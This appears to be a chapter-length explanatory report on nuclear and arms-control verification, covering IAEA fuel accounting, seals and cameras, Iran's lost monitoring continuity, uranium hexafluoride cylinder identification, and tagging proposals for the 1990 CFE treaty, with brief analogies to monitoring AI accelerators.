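| Everything, leaving a dummy | 2 | 342 | Cerenkov viewer |
| One tenth | 18 | 61 | Tomography under water |
| One hundredth | 178 | 7 | Laboratory analysis, or tomography if whole rods are gone |

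Inspectors can find a missing assembly by counting, and can identify a dummy with a simple test, such as checking whether it glows. To detect missing rods, the IAEA has a ring-shaped instrument that operators lower into the pool around an assembly. It records the gamma rays coming out on all sides and reconstructs a cross-section, much as a hospital scanner does, and it can reveal the removal of a single rod. NucNet's *IAEA unveils new tool for verifying contents of spent fuel assemblies* called a tool for counting the rods a key part of verifying that nobody has diverted the material in them.

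Detecting a slight shortfall in each item requires a precise measurement. According to Nuclear Engineering International, instruments that measure an item from outside have an uncertainty of 1 to 10 percent, compared with 0.1 to 1 percent for laboratory analysis of a sample. Sampling a finished assembly would require cutting into a rod, so inspectors look for small shortfalls at the factory, where they can sample pellets at the station that loads them into rods. At the reactor, tomography could detect a 1 percent shortfall in an assembly of 264 rods if it came from two or three missing rods. Checks at the reactor would probably miss a shortfall spread across all the rods, with each holding slightly less uranium than declared.

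Inspectors combine the methods. They might view most of the pool with the Cerenkov device and measure far fewer assemblies with the slower instrument. The IAEA designs such plans to make as few of its most precise measurements as possible.

### Seals

Seals and cameras let an inspector avoid repeating most of this work at every visit. Without them, item accounting would lose much of its advantage.

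The IAEA has used seals since its early inspections. IAEA (2022) includes a photograph of an inspector, Georges Rubinstein, fixing one to a valve at a plant in West Valley, New York, in August 1967, during the agency's first inspection of the processing of spent fuel from power reactors. The traditional seal is a small metal cap made of copper and brass. The inspector passes a wire around the object, brings it into the base of the seal and snaps the cap on. The inside surfaces of the cap and base have unique markings, so a thief would have to reproduce marks he can't see without breaking the seal in order to replace it. At a later visit the inspector examines the wire and casing, cuts the wire, and takes the seal to Vienna, where staff check whether it is genuine and whether anybody has opened it.

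That is slow, so an inspector may leave the plant with a seal that looks intact and learn only later that it was a copy. Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021) explained in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* that a seal inspectors could verify in the field would make their work more timely. The agency has since adopted one, the field verifiable passive seal. It is made of aluminium and polycarbonate with a unique pattern etched into the surface, and it needs no tools, battery or maintenance. The inspector checks it with a handheld reader to see at once whether anyone has tampered with it. In October 2022 the IAEA planned to expand its use from 2023 and eventually replace all the metal caps.

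Both of these are *passive* seals, which contain no electronics. The IAEA also uses *active* seals, in which a battery-powered circuit continuously monitors a loop, for example of optical fibre, and logs the time of each opening and closing. Encryption protects the seal's identity and data. These seals are reusable, and some can report remotely. Other seals work under water.

An inspector who finds a seal intact must also examine the container and how the seal is attached, because a thief could leave the seal alone and cut through the back of the container. The same would apply to a sealed server rack.

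Sweden plans to send spent fuel to an underground repository in casks, about one a day for decades. Each cask would be sealed before shipment and the seal removed on arrival. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2017) concluded that having inspectors handle every seal would be an onerous burden on the IAEA. Operators on the state's side could handle the seals instead, but the seals are meant to monitor those same operators. When the IAEA plans inspections in a state, it already considers whether the state is willing to let operators attach IAEA electronic seals to shipments. Electronic seals suit this purpose better than metal caps because they record when they were closed and opened.

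### Cameras and other monitors

Seals are of little use on something that people have to open regularly, so cameras cover the fuel pool. Taking a used assembly out of the building requires a heavy shielded cask and hours of crane work, so a picture every few minutes is enough to record it. Radiation monitors at the exits can detect irradiated fuel as it passes. Inspectors review the pictures with software, and where the state agrees, the equipment can send its data to the IAEA between visits.

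The agency has to be sure that the pictures are real. Its equipment encrypts the data and attaches a code that shows which device produced them and that nobody has altered them since. Inspectors also put seals on the camera housings. Before a new type of equipment goes into use, the agency or outside experts examine it for weaknesses that an adversary could exploit.

The type of material partly determines how long inspectors can rely on a seal or camera instead of a new count. A reactor core may stay closed for 18 months, and the seal covers the whole period. But the plutonium in spent fuel could be made into bomb components in one to three months, so an inspector who checks a seal once a year may discover a theft only after the weapon is finished. She has to check the seal more often or use one that reports remotely, even though she may not need to measure the fuel behind it for years. Specialists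 also recommend replacing seals periodically, because an attacker has more time to study a seal and prepare if it stays in place longer.

### When a seal or camera fails

If a worker damages a seal with a forklift, or staff have to cut one in an emergency, the state must notify the IAEA by the fastest means available, unless the state and the IAEA have agreed otherwise. A prompt report counts in the operator's favour, but the inspector still has to verify the material again.

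How much work an inspector has to do after a seal or camera fails depends on what she can still reach. If the seal on a closed core fails, she can look inside at the next refuelling. If the pool camera fails for ten minutes, that is too short for anyone to have loaded a cask. If it fails for two weeks, she has to recount the assemblies in the pool, read their numbers and measure a sample, probably a larger one than usual. Equipment that regularly reports its own condition helps keep such gaps short.

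A loaded storage cask is hard to re-verify because an operator may be unable to open it without returning it to a pool. Where re-verification is difficult, the IAEA normally applies two measures at once, such as a seal and a camera. If each fails 2 percent of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together only 0.04 percent of the time. But the failures often aren't independent, because a power cut, a fire, a war or an operator who wants to defeat both measures can disable them at once.

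### Iran

The 2015 agreement that limited Iran's uranium enrichment also let the IAEA monitor much of the country's nuclear industry. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the additional monitoring it had accepted under the agreement. Cameras continued to run for a time, but Iran kept the recordings, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras too. Some had covered workshops that made parts for *centrifuges*, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Without this monitoring, the IAEA could no longer determine how many centrifuges Iran had built.

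Its uranium account remained intact despite this, because inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement. Before June 2025 they inspected sites there almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites since, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear sites. Fighting wound down in April, but negotiations on Iran's nuclear work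 did not start.

According to the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, Iran had 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium (60 percent uranium-235) and 8,599.6 kg of uranium at lower enrichment before the strikes. After a 17-month gap in monitoring, the agency has lost continuity of knowledge of the highly enriched stock and knows neither the location nor the condition of either stock. The highly enriched stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the goal quantity of 25 kg, in a form that could be made into bomb components within weeks.

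The agency concluded that it cannot exclude diversion, but it has not found that diversion took place. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in June that there was a widespread impression that the stock had stayed where it was before the strikes, near the new Isfahan plant. That impression may well be right, but it is unverified. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* quoted the report as stating that the IAEA does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a network of tunnels at Isfahan, one of the sites targeted in the bombing.

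Iran has told the IAEA that talks on inspections cannot resume while the US president threatens further attacks on its nuclear sites. It has also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. Both wars followed IAEA findings, so this argument may partly explain why a government might refuse inspections, but the uranium still has to be accounted for. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years. The same month, Iran allowed inspectors into the Bushehr nuclear power plant, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that Grossi had proposed further gradual steps.

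### Starting the account again

Fuel at a power reactor such as Bushehr is relatively easy to account for. When an inspector returns after a year away, the assemblies she last saw should still be there, with the same numbers. She updates the books from the operator's records, counts the assemblies, measures a sample and puts on new seals. If everything agrees, she has good evidence that no fuel is missing, because an assembly that has spent years in a reactor is hard to replace with a convincing fake.

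To verify the enriched uranium, the IAEA would first need Iran to declare what it still has and where. Inspectors could then seal the material in place before measuring it, which the IAEA calls freezing, so that the stock did not change while they worked. They would have to examine and weigh the containers and determine the enrichment of the contents. They would probably measure everything, because sampling would save little work when the material is in a limited number of containers and a goal quantity is only 25 kg of uranium-235. The result has to match the last verified inventory, adjusted for whatever Iran says has happened since.

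The bombing may have made exact accounting impossible. Suppose inspectors find 400 kg in intact containers. The missing 40.9 kg would contain 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost exactly one goal quantity. It might be under rubble, it might have leaked from broken containers into the soil, or somebody might have taken it. A container burst by an explosion no longer counts as an item. Its contents become bulk material, much of which cannot be weighed, so inspectors can no longer expect the difference between the recorded and measured amounts to be zero.

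Even if the match were perfect, Iran could have used some of the stock and replaced it with newly enriched uranium, if it had a working enrichment plant that nobody was watching. This is one reason the uninspected plant at Isfahan matters so much to the account. Inspectors would need to visit it, compare its layout with Iran's description, take swipe samples for traces of enriched uranium, and go through the operating records for the months they missed.

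The centrifuges are even harder to account for than the uranium. Inspectors can compare the uranium they find with a figure from June 2025, but they have had no reliable figure for centrifuge production since 2021. Even if they returned and counted every machine in the declared plants, they could not calculate how many might be elsewhere, because they have no total to subtract that count from.

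## Uranium cylinders that travel between plants

A fuel assembly usually makes one trip to a reactor and one away from it. Before the assembly is made, its uranium travels between plants as *uranium hexafluoride*, a compound that is solid at room temperature and turns to gas when heated. A conversion plant makes the compound from uranium ore concentrate, an enrichment plant raises its share of uranium-235, and a fuel plant turns it into pellets. These plants are often in different countries, and companies ship the uranium between them in steel cylinders that they refill for decades. Each plant keeps its own account, so a cylinder on a ship or truck is outside every plant's accounting area.

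### The cylinders and their numbers

The industry uses a few standard models of cylinder. *Preliminary Concept of Operations for a Global Cylinder Identification and Monitoring System* (Whitaker, White-Horton and Morgan, 2013), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, gives these figures for the two main ones.

| Model | Diameter | Usual contents | Usual journey | Moved per year | Price when new |
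|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30B | 30 inches (76 cm) | Low-enriched uranium, up to 5% uranium-235 | Enrichment plant to fuel plant | About 7,000 | $5,000–6,000 |
| 48Y | 48 inches (122 cm) | Natural uranium | Conversion plant to enrichment plant | About 9,000 | $10,000–12,000 |

Enrichment plants also fill about 8,000 of the larger cylinders a year with *depleted uranium*, the leftover material that contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium, and store them. According to *Global Monitoring of Uranium Hexafluoride Cylinders* (White-Horton, 2013), about 20,000 cylinders were in active circulation at any time, and nobody had a complete list of them. Each can hold enough uranium-235 to make two goal quantities of highly enriched uranium, or 50 kg.

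The cylinders' owners are mostly companies that convert or enrich uranium or make fuel, such as Cameco, Urenco and Westinghouse. They lend and sell cylinders to one another. A cylinder can remain in service for more than 40 years, but nobody may fill it unless it has passed an inspection and pressure test in the previous five years.

*UF6 Cylinder Numbering* (2026), a standard from the World Nuclear Transport Institute, an industry body, describes how companies identify uranium hexafluoride (UF6) cylinders. The buyer of a new cylinder chooses its serial number, which goes on a metal plate welded to the valve end. Nothing prevents two buyers from choosing the same number. Number formats vary between companies, and some owners use four or more in their own fleets. The plates are also hard to read because the text is small, workers stack the cylinders close together, and the plates wear out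 in the weather, as *Content-Specific Challenges for Uranium Hexafluoride* points out. People copy numbers wrongly and receive more radiation while trying to read them.

Many owners therefore add their own labels, some with barcodes. These help at the owner's site, but a cylinder may then carry several numbers, and staff at the next plant may not know which one to use. IAEA inspectors don't rely on the labels, because the labels vary between owners and someone could alter them or move them to another cylinder.

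The operator gives the uranium in a cylinder its own batch number and reports to the authorities under that number, probably without mentioning the cylinder. The plant that receives the uranium may give it a different batch number.

### Matching a shipment with a receipt

Suppose an enrichment plant ships a cylinder with 1,500 kg of uranium at 5 percent enrichment. It contains 75 kg of uranium-235, which is one goal quantity of low-enriched uranium. The enrichment plant deducts the 1,500 kg from its books, and the fuel plant that receives the cylinder adds the same amount to its own, because the rules require a receiver to start from the shipper's figure. The fuel plant then weighs the cylinder, subtracts its empty weight and finds 1,497 kg.

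The 3 kg is a shipper/receiver difference, like the gaps at Tokai and THORP. The fuel plant reports it as an adjustment, dated the day it settled the new figure, and lowers its book inventory to 1,497 kg. Otherwise, the 3 kg would appear as material unaccounted for at the next physical inventory. The IAEA's accounting handbook suggests a fuel plant have a separate accounting area for the material it receives, so that disagreements with suppliers don't obscure losses inside the plant. Operators should investigate large differences, and in extreme cases the state must send the IAEA a special report.

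A shipper/receiver difference can exist only once the cylinder has arrived. The IAEA checks whether it arrived by comparing the two states' reports, a process called *transit matching*. For large enough exports, the exporting state must also notify the agency in advance, normally at least two weeks before the material is prepared for shipping.

Matching is slow even when everybody meets the deadlines. A state has 30 days after the end of the month to report a change in inventory. If the cylinder leaves on 3 March, its departure must be reported by 30 April. If it arrives on 20 April, its arrival must be reported by 30 May, 88 days after it left. Every quarter, the IAEA sends each state a list of unmatched foreign shipments and receipts, leaving out amounts below about 0.002 of a goal quantity, which is 3 kg for this uranium. A cylinder holds 500 times that amount, so an unmatched one would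 appear on the list, but the agency would still have to establish whether it was missing or somebody had filed a report late or copied a number wrongly.

If the shipper and receiver report different batch numbers, the agency has to pair the two reports by other details, such as dates and weights. This is harder because cylinders of the same model often hold similar amounts. The handbook recommends that the receiving state keep the shipper's batch number but does not require it.

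Whitaker and colleagues found that matching could take 6 to 12 months. By their worst-case estimate, a state with a moderately sized enrichment plant could turn the contents of one cylinder into 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form in 90 days from natural uranium, or in 30 days from low-enriched uranium. Low-enriched uranium takes less time because about 70 percent of the enrichment work has already been done. If time is proportional to work, the same plant would need 27 days for the remaining 30 percent.

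These times are shorter than the three to twelve months the IAEA generally allows for low-enriched uranium. They assume that the state already has an enrichment plant, either a secret one or one it can misuse. A state without such a plant would gain little from stealing a cylinder. The case for faster matching therefore depends on how likely secret enrichment is.

### What two correct accounts can miss

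While the cylinder is in transit, the enrichment plant's books balance because the operator has deducted it, and the fuel plant's books balance because it hasn't arrived. If somebody steals it on the way, an inspector can detect the theft only by comparing the two plants' accounts, because a count at either site won't reveal it.

Whitaker and colleagues also considered cylinders that never enter the accounts. An operator could bring an undeclared cylinder of natural uranium to a declared enrichment plant, enrich the uranium and remove the product in another undeclared cylinder. The accounts would still balance because they included none of this uranium. The operator could also secretly fill a cylinder recorded as empty, or put a copy of a genuine number plate on an undeclared cylinder. They concluded that the IAEA had limited means of detecting undeclared feed or recognizing undeclared cylinders,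 and could not list all the cylinders in a country.

The agency lacked such a list because its accounts record uranium, not containers. This is also why proposals for a worldwide identifier arose from cylinders rather than fuel assemblies. A fuel assembly's number stays with the same uranium, but a cylinder may carry one company's uranium this year and another's the next, and it almost disappears from the accounts between fillings. Cylinders also cross borders, change owners and look like thousands of others, so an inspector who finds one needs a way to learn where it last was and what it was supposed to contain.

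### The proposal for a worldwide scheme

Researchers at Oak Ridge had been working on the problem for some years. *Results from a Demonstration of RF-Based UF6 Cylinder Accounting and Tracking System* (Pickett, Kovacic and colleagues, 2008) reported on a trial of radio tags at a United States Enrichment Corporation site. In *Global Identification and Monitoring of UF6 Cylinders*, White, McCowan and colleagues (2010) expected nuclear power to grow, and with it the uranium trade and the risk that somebody would mishandle, steal or divert a cylinder. They acknowledged that shipments typically caused few problems, so their case for the scheme rested on possible future incidents rather than a record of thefts.

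In 2011 the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the country's nuclear weapons and nonproliferation programs, started a five-year project to demonstrate a cylinder monitoring system. The 2013 concept had four parts:

- an identifier on every cylinder that machines could read and that would show tampering
- handheld and fixed readers at the plants
- a registry with the last reported location of each cylinder, in states with and without nuclear weapons
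- a separate IAEA database for the sites it inspects

The registry would not track cylinders in transit. Plants would report arrivals and departures sooner than the monthly deadline, for example within ten days. The system would then notify the IAEA of anything unusual, such as a cylinder that had not arrived 90 days after it left. The project team estimated that a state might need only 30 days to enrich the contents of a stolen cylinder of low-enriched uranium, so a 90-day notice would be too slow. The team called notice within 30 days desirable but did not require it.

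The fixed readers were meant to detect undeclared cylinders. A reader at an enrichment plant's feed station, where workers connect cylinders to the process, could flag a cylinder that was missing from the registry, was supposed to be empty, or had not been reported as received. If the same number appeared at two plants in the same period, one of the plates was probably a copy. Inspectors could use an alert to decide where to look, though it would not automatically lead to an inspection. If a plant refused to let the equipment send data off site, inspectors would not see the alert until their next visit.

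The identifier belongs to the cylinder, so the scheme could not show whether somebody had removed the uranium. The team listed moving uranium from a declared cylinder to an undeclared one as one way to cheat, and acknowledged that the system would not detect it. To catch this, inspectors would need other measures where workers fill and empty cylinders.

Much of the improvement in matching would come from faster reports and a common number, which could be an ordinary serial number. Resistance to copying matters more when an operator wants to pass off an undeclared cylinder as a declared one. The team recognized that the scheme could be introduced in stages, and that a standard number format would reduce errors even without the registry.

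### Costs, objections and trials

Before anyone had chosen a technology, the project set cost targets of $100 to $300 for each identifier, which the cylinder owners would pay, and $500 to $2,000 for each reader. Identifiers for 20,000 cylinders would cost $2 million to $6 million in total, and each would add 1 to 6 percent to the price of a new cylinder. A plant would need only one or two readers to report to the registry. The team expected that fitting identifiers to the existing cylinders would take three to five years, with much of the work done during the inspections that each cylinder already needs every five years.

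Companies had their own reasons to want a common number. Dekker explained in *Uniform identification system for UF6 cylinders* that the existing numbers often did not fit standard business software, so each plant had to assign a second code to its cylinders. The companies that the Oak Ridge team briefed were all interested in a shared identifier, but they asked who would apply it, what would happen if it was damaged, what the registry would contain and who could see it. They also worried about the cost of replacing systems that already worked. Another concern was that a fixed reader in the wrong place might reveal commercial secrets.

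The team had deliberately left the choice of technology open. The identifier had to survive wide changes in temperature and contact with corrosive hydrogen fluoride gas, and last at least ten years. After later tests, the US program favored a square two-dimensional barcode, marked by laser on a stainless steel plate. Staff could scan a barcode 1.4 inches wide from up to a metre away and at an angle, as the industry wanted.

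In April 2016 a team took a prototype to Vienna to test it with the IAEA. *A Field Evaluation of a Prototype Global Identifier for UF6 Cylinders* describes how industry came to lead a project that the US government had started over proliferation concerns.

### What the industry adopted

*WNTI Working Group on UF6 Cylinder Identification*, by Charette and Whitaker, describes a group that WNTI set up in May 2014 to agree on a format for cylinder identifiers and explore ways of marking them on cylinders. WNTI published its first standard in June 2017. Charette reported that the IAEA thought unique identifiers would help it verify cylinders more effectively if they also showed tampering. The plan was to start by marking new cylinders at the factory.

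The 2026 version of the standard uses a cylinder number made up of four letters and six digits. Three letters identify the owner, such as URE for Urenco or KAP for Kazatomprom, and the owner chooses the rest. WNTI reserves the prefixes so that two companies do not use the same one, and each owner has to avoid repeating a number within its own fleet. For a new cylinder, the number should also be the serial number on the plate. The barcode is optional. Owners of existing cylinders may add the number on an adhesive label, and a company that buys a used cylinder may give it a new number.

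The industry has adopted an identifier for cylinders, but it is not a tag, because anyone with a printer can copy the label. WNTI's *Standard for UF6 Cylinder Identification* (2021) mentions that welding the identifier to the cylinder would let the IAEA verify that it is genuine, but describes this as an additional feature. WNTI calls the format a "preferred" identifier and considers the existing numbering adequate for the industry's own logistics. The standard does not set up a worldwide registry of cylinders or require plants to report their movements to one.

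A company can now give a cylinder a number that no other owner should be using, which makes it easier for shipper and receiver to confirm that they mean the same cylinder. The number doesn't yet help the IAEA much with transit matching. WNTI notes that safeguards reports still identify the uranium by batch and will probably omit the cylinder's number, and that inspectors still check cylinders against the lists by hand. The IAEA could use the number in matching only if states added it to their reports.

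## Tanks in Europe and the argument for tags

A uranium cylinder that leaves one company's books should soon appear in another's, but a tank moves between barracks, training grounds and repair shops on its own army's orders, and no outside company has a record of its arrival. In the late 1980s this complicated talks between NATO, the Western military alliance, and the Warsaw Pact, its Soviet-led counterpart. Each had more than 20,000 tanks in Europe, and both wanted to agree on a cap. In *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (1989), Steve Fetter and Thomas Garwin proposed fixing a tag to every weapon a treaty allows. A year later, they applied the idea to the European talks in the chapter *Tags*.

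### From a cap to a ban

A total ban on a weapon is easier to check than a cap, because a single sighting proves a violation. Under a cap of 20,000 tanks, an inspector who sees a tank learns almost nothing about compliance, because it may be one of the 20,000 allowed. A ban also ends training, testing and repair, which a cheater could use to explain away suspicious activity under a cap. Earlier treaties capped missile silos, bombers and submarines, which satellites can count, but mobile missiles are designed to move around the countryside, and satellites often can't see them.

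Fetter and Garwin wanted to give a cap on weapons the advantages of a ban. The parties would make only one tag for each weapon the treaty allowed and fix it to an essential part of that weapon. The cap would then become a ban on untagged weapons, and a single untagged tank would be evidence of a violation, whether an inspector found it or a citizen of the country that owned it reported it. Such a tank is much harder to explain away than an estimate from other ways of counting, which can only suggest that the total is too high. A government can dispute an estimate, and the dispute may discredit the data behind it.

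### Double counting

Suppose inspectors find 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at a second in June and 50 at a third in December. The owner might have 120 missiles, or only 50 that he moved from site to site, or 200 if the first two sites received more after the inspectors left. The inspectors can conclude only that he had at least 50 in December. An operator could create the same uncertainty by moving accelerators between data centers.

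One remedy is to inspect all the sites at the same time, a stricter version of the IAEA's precaution against borrowed fuel. Fetter and Garwin thought this would take too many inspectors and host-country guides. It would also reveal where every weapon was at one moment, which an enemy could use to destroy them all in a surprise attack.

Another remedy is a declared roster, in which the owner periodically states how many missiles are at each site. The figures add up to a total, and inspectors can check them site by site. If the owner moves missiles to make one site's count come out right, another site will be short. Fetter and Garwin accepted that a roster would reduce the problem, but objected that it gives no assurance that inspectors have seen every missile at a site.

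With tags, inspectors don't need to know the total number of missiles. They check whether each missile they find has a genuine tag, and it doesn't matter where the missile was the month before.

### The odds of finding a violation

Fetter and Garwin illustrated the benefit with 100 untagged missiles hidden in an area where the owner is allowed to deploy tagged ones. Each inspection covers 1 percent of the area, and inspectors have a 20 percent chance of spotting any missile in the part they search. The chance that one inspection finds a particular missile is therefore 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002. The chance that it misses all 100 is 0.998 to the power of 100, or 82 percent, so it has an 18 percent chance of finding at least one. Four inspections a year for two years make eight, and the chance of finding at least one missile rises to 80 percent:

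1 − 0.998^(100 × 8) = 0.80

This result does not depend on how many missiles the treaty allows, but an estimate of the total would. If the cap were 1,000, the eight inspections would find an average of 16 missiles if the owner complied and 17.6 if he had 100 too many. Chance alone would often change the number found by four in either direction, so inspectors who relied on counting couldn't tell the two cases apart.

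The calculation assumes that the owner scatters the untagged missiles. If the owner parked all 100 in one spot, the eight inspections would have about an 8 percent chance of covering it, although satellites might spot such a large group. Smaller violations are also harder to detect. For ten scattered missiles, the chance of finding any within two years is about 15 percent.

Even a number painted on each tank would help a little. In Fetter and Garwin's example, an owner has 20,000 legal tanks at 50 sites and adds 2,000 more with duplicate numbers, keeping matching tanks at different sites. Every week inspectors visit two sites and read the numbers on a tenth of the tanks there. They catch him only if both tanks with the same number are in their samples. The chance of that is 1.4 percent a week and about 50 percent over a year. If the legal tanks have tags that he cannot copy, one tank in eleven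 is untagged, and a sample of 40 tanks at a single site has a 98 percent chance of including at least one untagged tank.

The gap between 1.4 and 98 percent is so large partly because the owner in this example has not declared how many tanks each site holds. If he had declared 400 at each, an inspector could count 440 and find the violation without reading any tank's number. Negotiators in Europe eventually chose this cheaper method.

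### What a tag must do

A single missing tag can count as evidence only if the tags meet several requirements. The most basic is that they must be hard to copy, and Fetter and Garwin described three ways to achieve this. Inspectors could record a natural pattern that nobody can reproduce, such as the roughness of a metal surface. The tag's makers could build in subtle features, such as an unusual mix of isotopes, and keep them secret from the item's owner. Or the tag could contain secret codes.

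In the simplest coded version, each tag holds a series of secret numbers. At each reading it transmits one number and then erases it, and the inspectors check that number against their master list. An owner can't fake a tag by recording the exchange, because each number is valid only once. To copy the tag, he would have to extract the unused numbers from the chip, so the chip needs a shield that destroys its contents if anyone breaks in. Fetter and Garwin suggested testing any design beforehand by offering a prize to anyone who could defeat it.

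It should also be impossible to fool the tag reader, which Fetter and Garwin called *spoofing*. If inspectors read tags from a distance by radio or infrared, an owner could fit an illegal tank with a relay that passes the signal to a genuine tag elsewhere and sends back its reply. Fetter and Garwin proposed including the time and place in the tag's reply to prevent this. Inspectors who can touch the tag don't have this problem.

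A tag can be removable as long as its removal shows, but it should be on a part of the weapon that is hard to swap. An owner could move a tagged fender from tank to tank, but a turret is expensive and hard to swap, so a limit on turrets is nearly a limit on tanks. The tags should also go on promptly, because otherwise the owner could keep a reserve of tags and attach them to whatever the inspectors were about to see.

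A tag should reveal no more than the treaty requires. A radio beacon on every tank would let satellites count them, but it would also guide warheads to them. Even a harmless tag might show how many tanks were out of service. The owner will also worry about hidden transmitters or explosives. The other side could reassure him by supplying twice as many tags as he needs and letting him pick half at random to take apart.

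False alarms have to be very rare. NATO wanted to allow 142,200 weapons in Europe, and if one tag in a thousand failed, 142 legal weapons would look like violations. A tank without a working tag would then be weak evidence of a violation, and an owner might even cause failures on purpose before moving illegal weapons. Fetter and Garwin didn't expect cost to be a serious obstacle. Even at $15,000 each, tags for all the weapons would have cost about $2 billion, when the two alliances were spending hundreds of billions a year on their forces.

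### A roster that answers yes or no

Tags with serial numbers can also enforce separate limits for different regions. Most simply, the owner could give the inspectors a roster of the numbers allowed in each zone. But a full roster shows how an army has distributed its tanks, and perhaps where it is weak. Fetter and Garwin therefore proposed keeping the roster confidential by depositing it with a neutral judge, who would answer only yes or no to questions such as whether tank 1197 was allowed in zone 11. *Two techniques for verifying conventional reductions*, published in *Arms Control Today* in 1989, had also presented tags and an "envelope scheme" as ways to reduce the data that the alliances would have to exchange.

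Fetter and Garwin added that cryptography could replace the judge. One method uses a *hash function*, a calculation that turns any input into a short string of characters. Nobody can work out the input from the string. For each tank, the owner runs the tank's number, its zone and a long random code through the function. He gives the inspectors the resulting strings in numerical order. When an inspector finds tank 1197 in zone 11, the owner reveals its random code. She repeats the calculation and checks that the result matches the string she already has.

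The owner can't change the zone afterwards, because a different zone would produce a different string. The inspector learns the zone of a tank she has already seen and nothing about the others, though she can work out from the length of the list how many tanks the owner has declared. She should be able to ask only about tanks she has found, because if she could ask about any number and any zone, she could reconstruct the whole roster with enough questions.

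### What tags cannot find

Fetter and Garwin acknowledged that an army could train with its tagged tanks and keep untagged ones of the same type in warehouses until shortly before a war. Tags would still make this harder, because the untagged tanks could never pass through an inspected factory, depot or repair shop. The army would need a separate secret system for them, and more people would know about the violation. This argument is stronger for missiles than for tanks, because missiles need test flights that satellites can observe.

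Fetter and Garwin also doubted that an inspector would ever find an untagged weapon on an official visit, because an owner who had one at a site would invent reasons to delay or refuse the inspection. The other side would then have to rely on the refusal itself or on signs that equipment had left in a hurry. They called this a paradox, because other countries might come to accept only an untagged weapon as proof, and the owner can always withhold that proof. They expected tags to be excellent for building confidence between countries that were complying.

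Tags also cannot make up for a vague definition. Fetter and Garwin gave the example of a limit on soldiers, in which each soldier would carry an identity card with his thumbprint as a tag. If inspectors found an armed man in uniform without a card, the government could claim he was a police officer. Negotiators might also argue endlessly about the technical details of tags while avoiding more fundamental disagreements. Fetter and Garwin advised adding tags only if an agreement would be impossible without them.

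### The 1990 treaty

On 19 November 1990 the 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which did not rely on tags. The treaty capped five types of weapon between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, an area of more than 6 million square kilometres. *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991) gives the limits and what each alliance declared it had.

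| Weapon | Limit for each alliance | NATO had | Warsaw Pact had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 24,366 | 31,713 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 34,228 | 41,832 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 20,744 | 24,754 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,708 | 8,368 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,594 | 1,662 |

Lower limits applied to zones near the border between the alliances, so that neither could mass its forces there for a surprise attack. No single country could have more than 13,300 tanks. Each alliance also had to keep at least 3,500 of its permitted 20,000 tanks in storage rather than in active units. Each storage site had to have a continuous fence and no more than three gates, so inspectors could treat it as a small accounting area.

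The treaty used a declared roster of the kind that Fetter and Garwin had considered insufficient by itself. Each state had to report every year how many weapons of each type it had and where they were, unit by unit. The accounts were organized by *object of verification*, typically a regiment, an air base or a storage site with weapons limited by the treaty. NATO declared 1,899 of these objects and the Warsaw Pact 1,507.

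Each country had to accept inspections in proportion to its number of objects of verification. The quota was 20 percent of those objects in the first 120 days, when inspectors checked the opening figures. It fell to 10 percent a year during the three years of cuts that followed because inspectors could also watch the destruction of weapons without any quota, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis*. It returned to 20 percent for a 120-day check after the cuts, then became 15 percent a year.

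Inspectors compared what they found at each site with the declared figures. The host could keep them out of rooms with doors no more than two metres wide, since a tank would not fit through. States could use part of the quota for *challenge inspections* of areas of up to 65 square kilometres where the host had declared nothing. A host could refuse a challenge inspection if it gave reasonable assurance that the area held no weapons limited by the treaty.

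### How good were the odds?

The formula for sampling fuel assemblies also works for regiments. In the first 120 days, NATO countries could make 301 inspections in the Warsaw Pact. If they used the maximum of 45 for challenge inspections, 256 would remain for the 1,507 declared objects, enough to inspect 17 percent of them. If 15 of those objects (1 percent) had more weapons than declared, the chance of missing all 15 would be 0.83 to the power of 15, or 6 percent, so NATO would have a 94 percent chance of finding at least one.

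Koulik and Kokoski used a slightly simpler formula and also found that inspections would probably detect a violation at 1 percent of the sites. They pointed out that concentrating a 10 percent surplus at so few sites would require about ten times the permitted number of weapons at each. If the owner spread the surplus over 10 percent of the sites, 40 inspections would find it with 99 percent probability. They acknowledged that they had ignored weapons in transit between sites, and that challenge inspections would have to deal separately with any surplus hidden at undeclared places.

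Declared figures for each site also help prevent double counting, because inspectors compare the tanks they find with the number listed there. An owner who covered a shortage with tanks from another base would leave that base short, without knowing which base NATO would inspect next. But with enough notice of a visit, he could hide surplus tanks in a forest. A tag would not reveal those tanks either, unless somebody found them.

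### Why negotiators did without tags

The cost and complexity of elaborate methods counted against them. Koulik and Kokoski list "sophisticated tagging technology", permanent observation posts and factory monitoring among the measures the negotiators left out. The United States had proposed stationing inspectors at hundreds of weapons plants but withdrew the idea in January 1990 after several allies objected. According to Lowenthal's *The CFE Treaty* (1992), the allies feared that the inspectors would learn industrial secrets and give American arms exporters an advantage.

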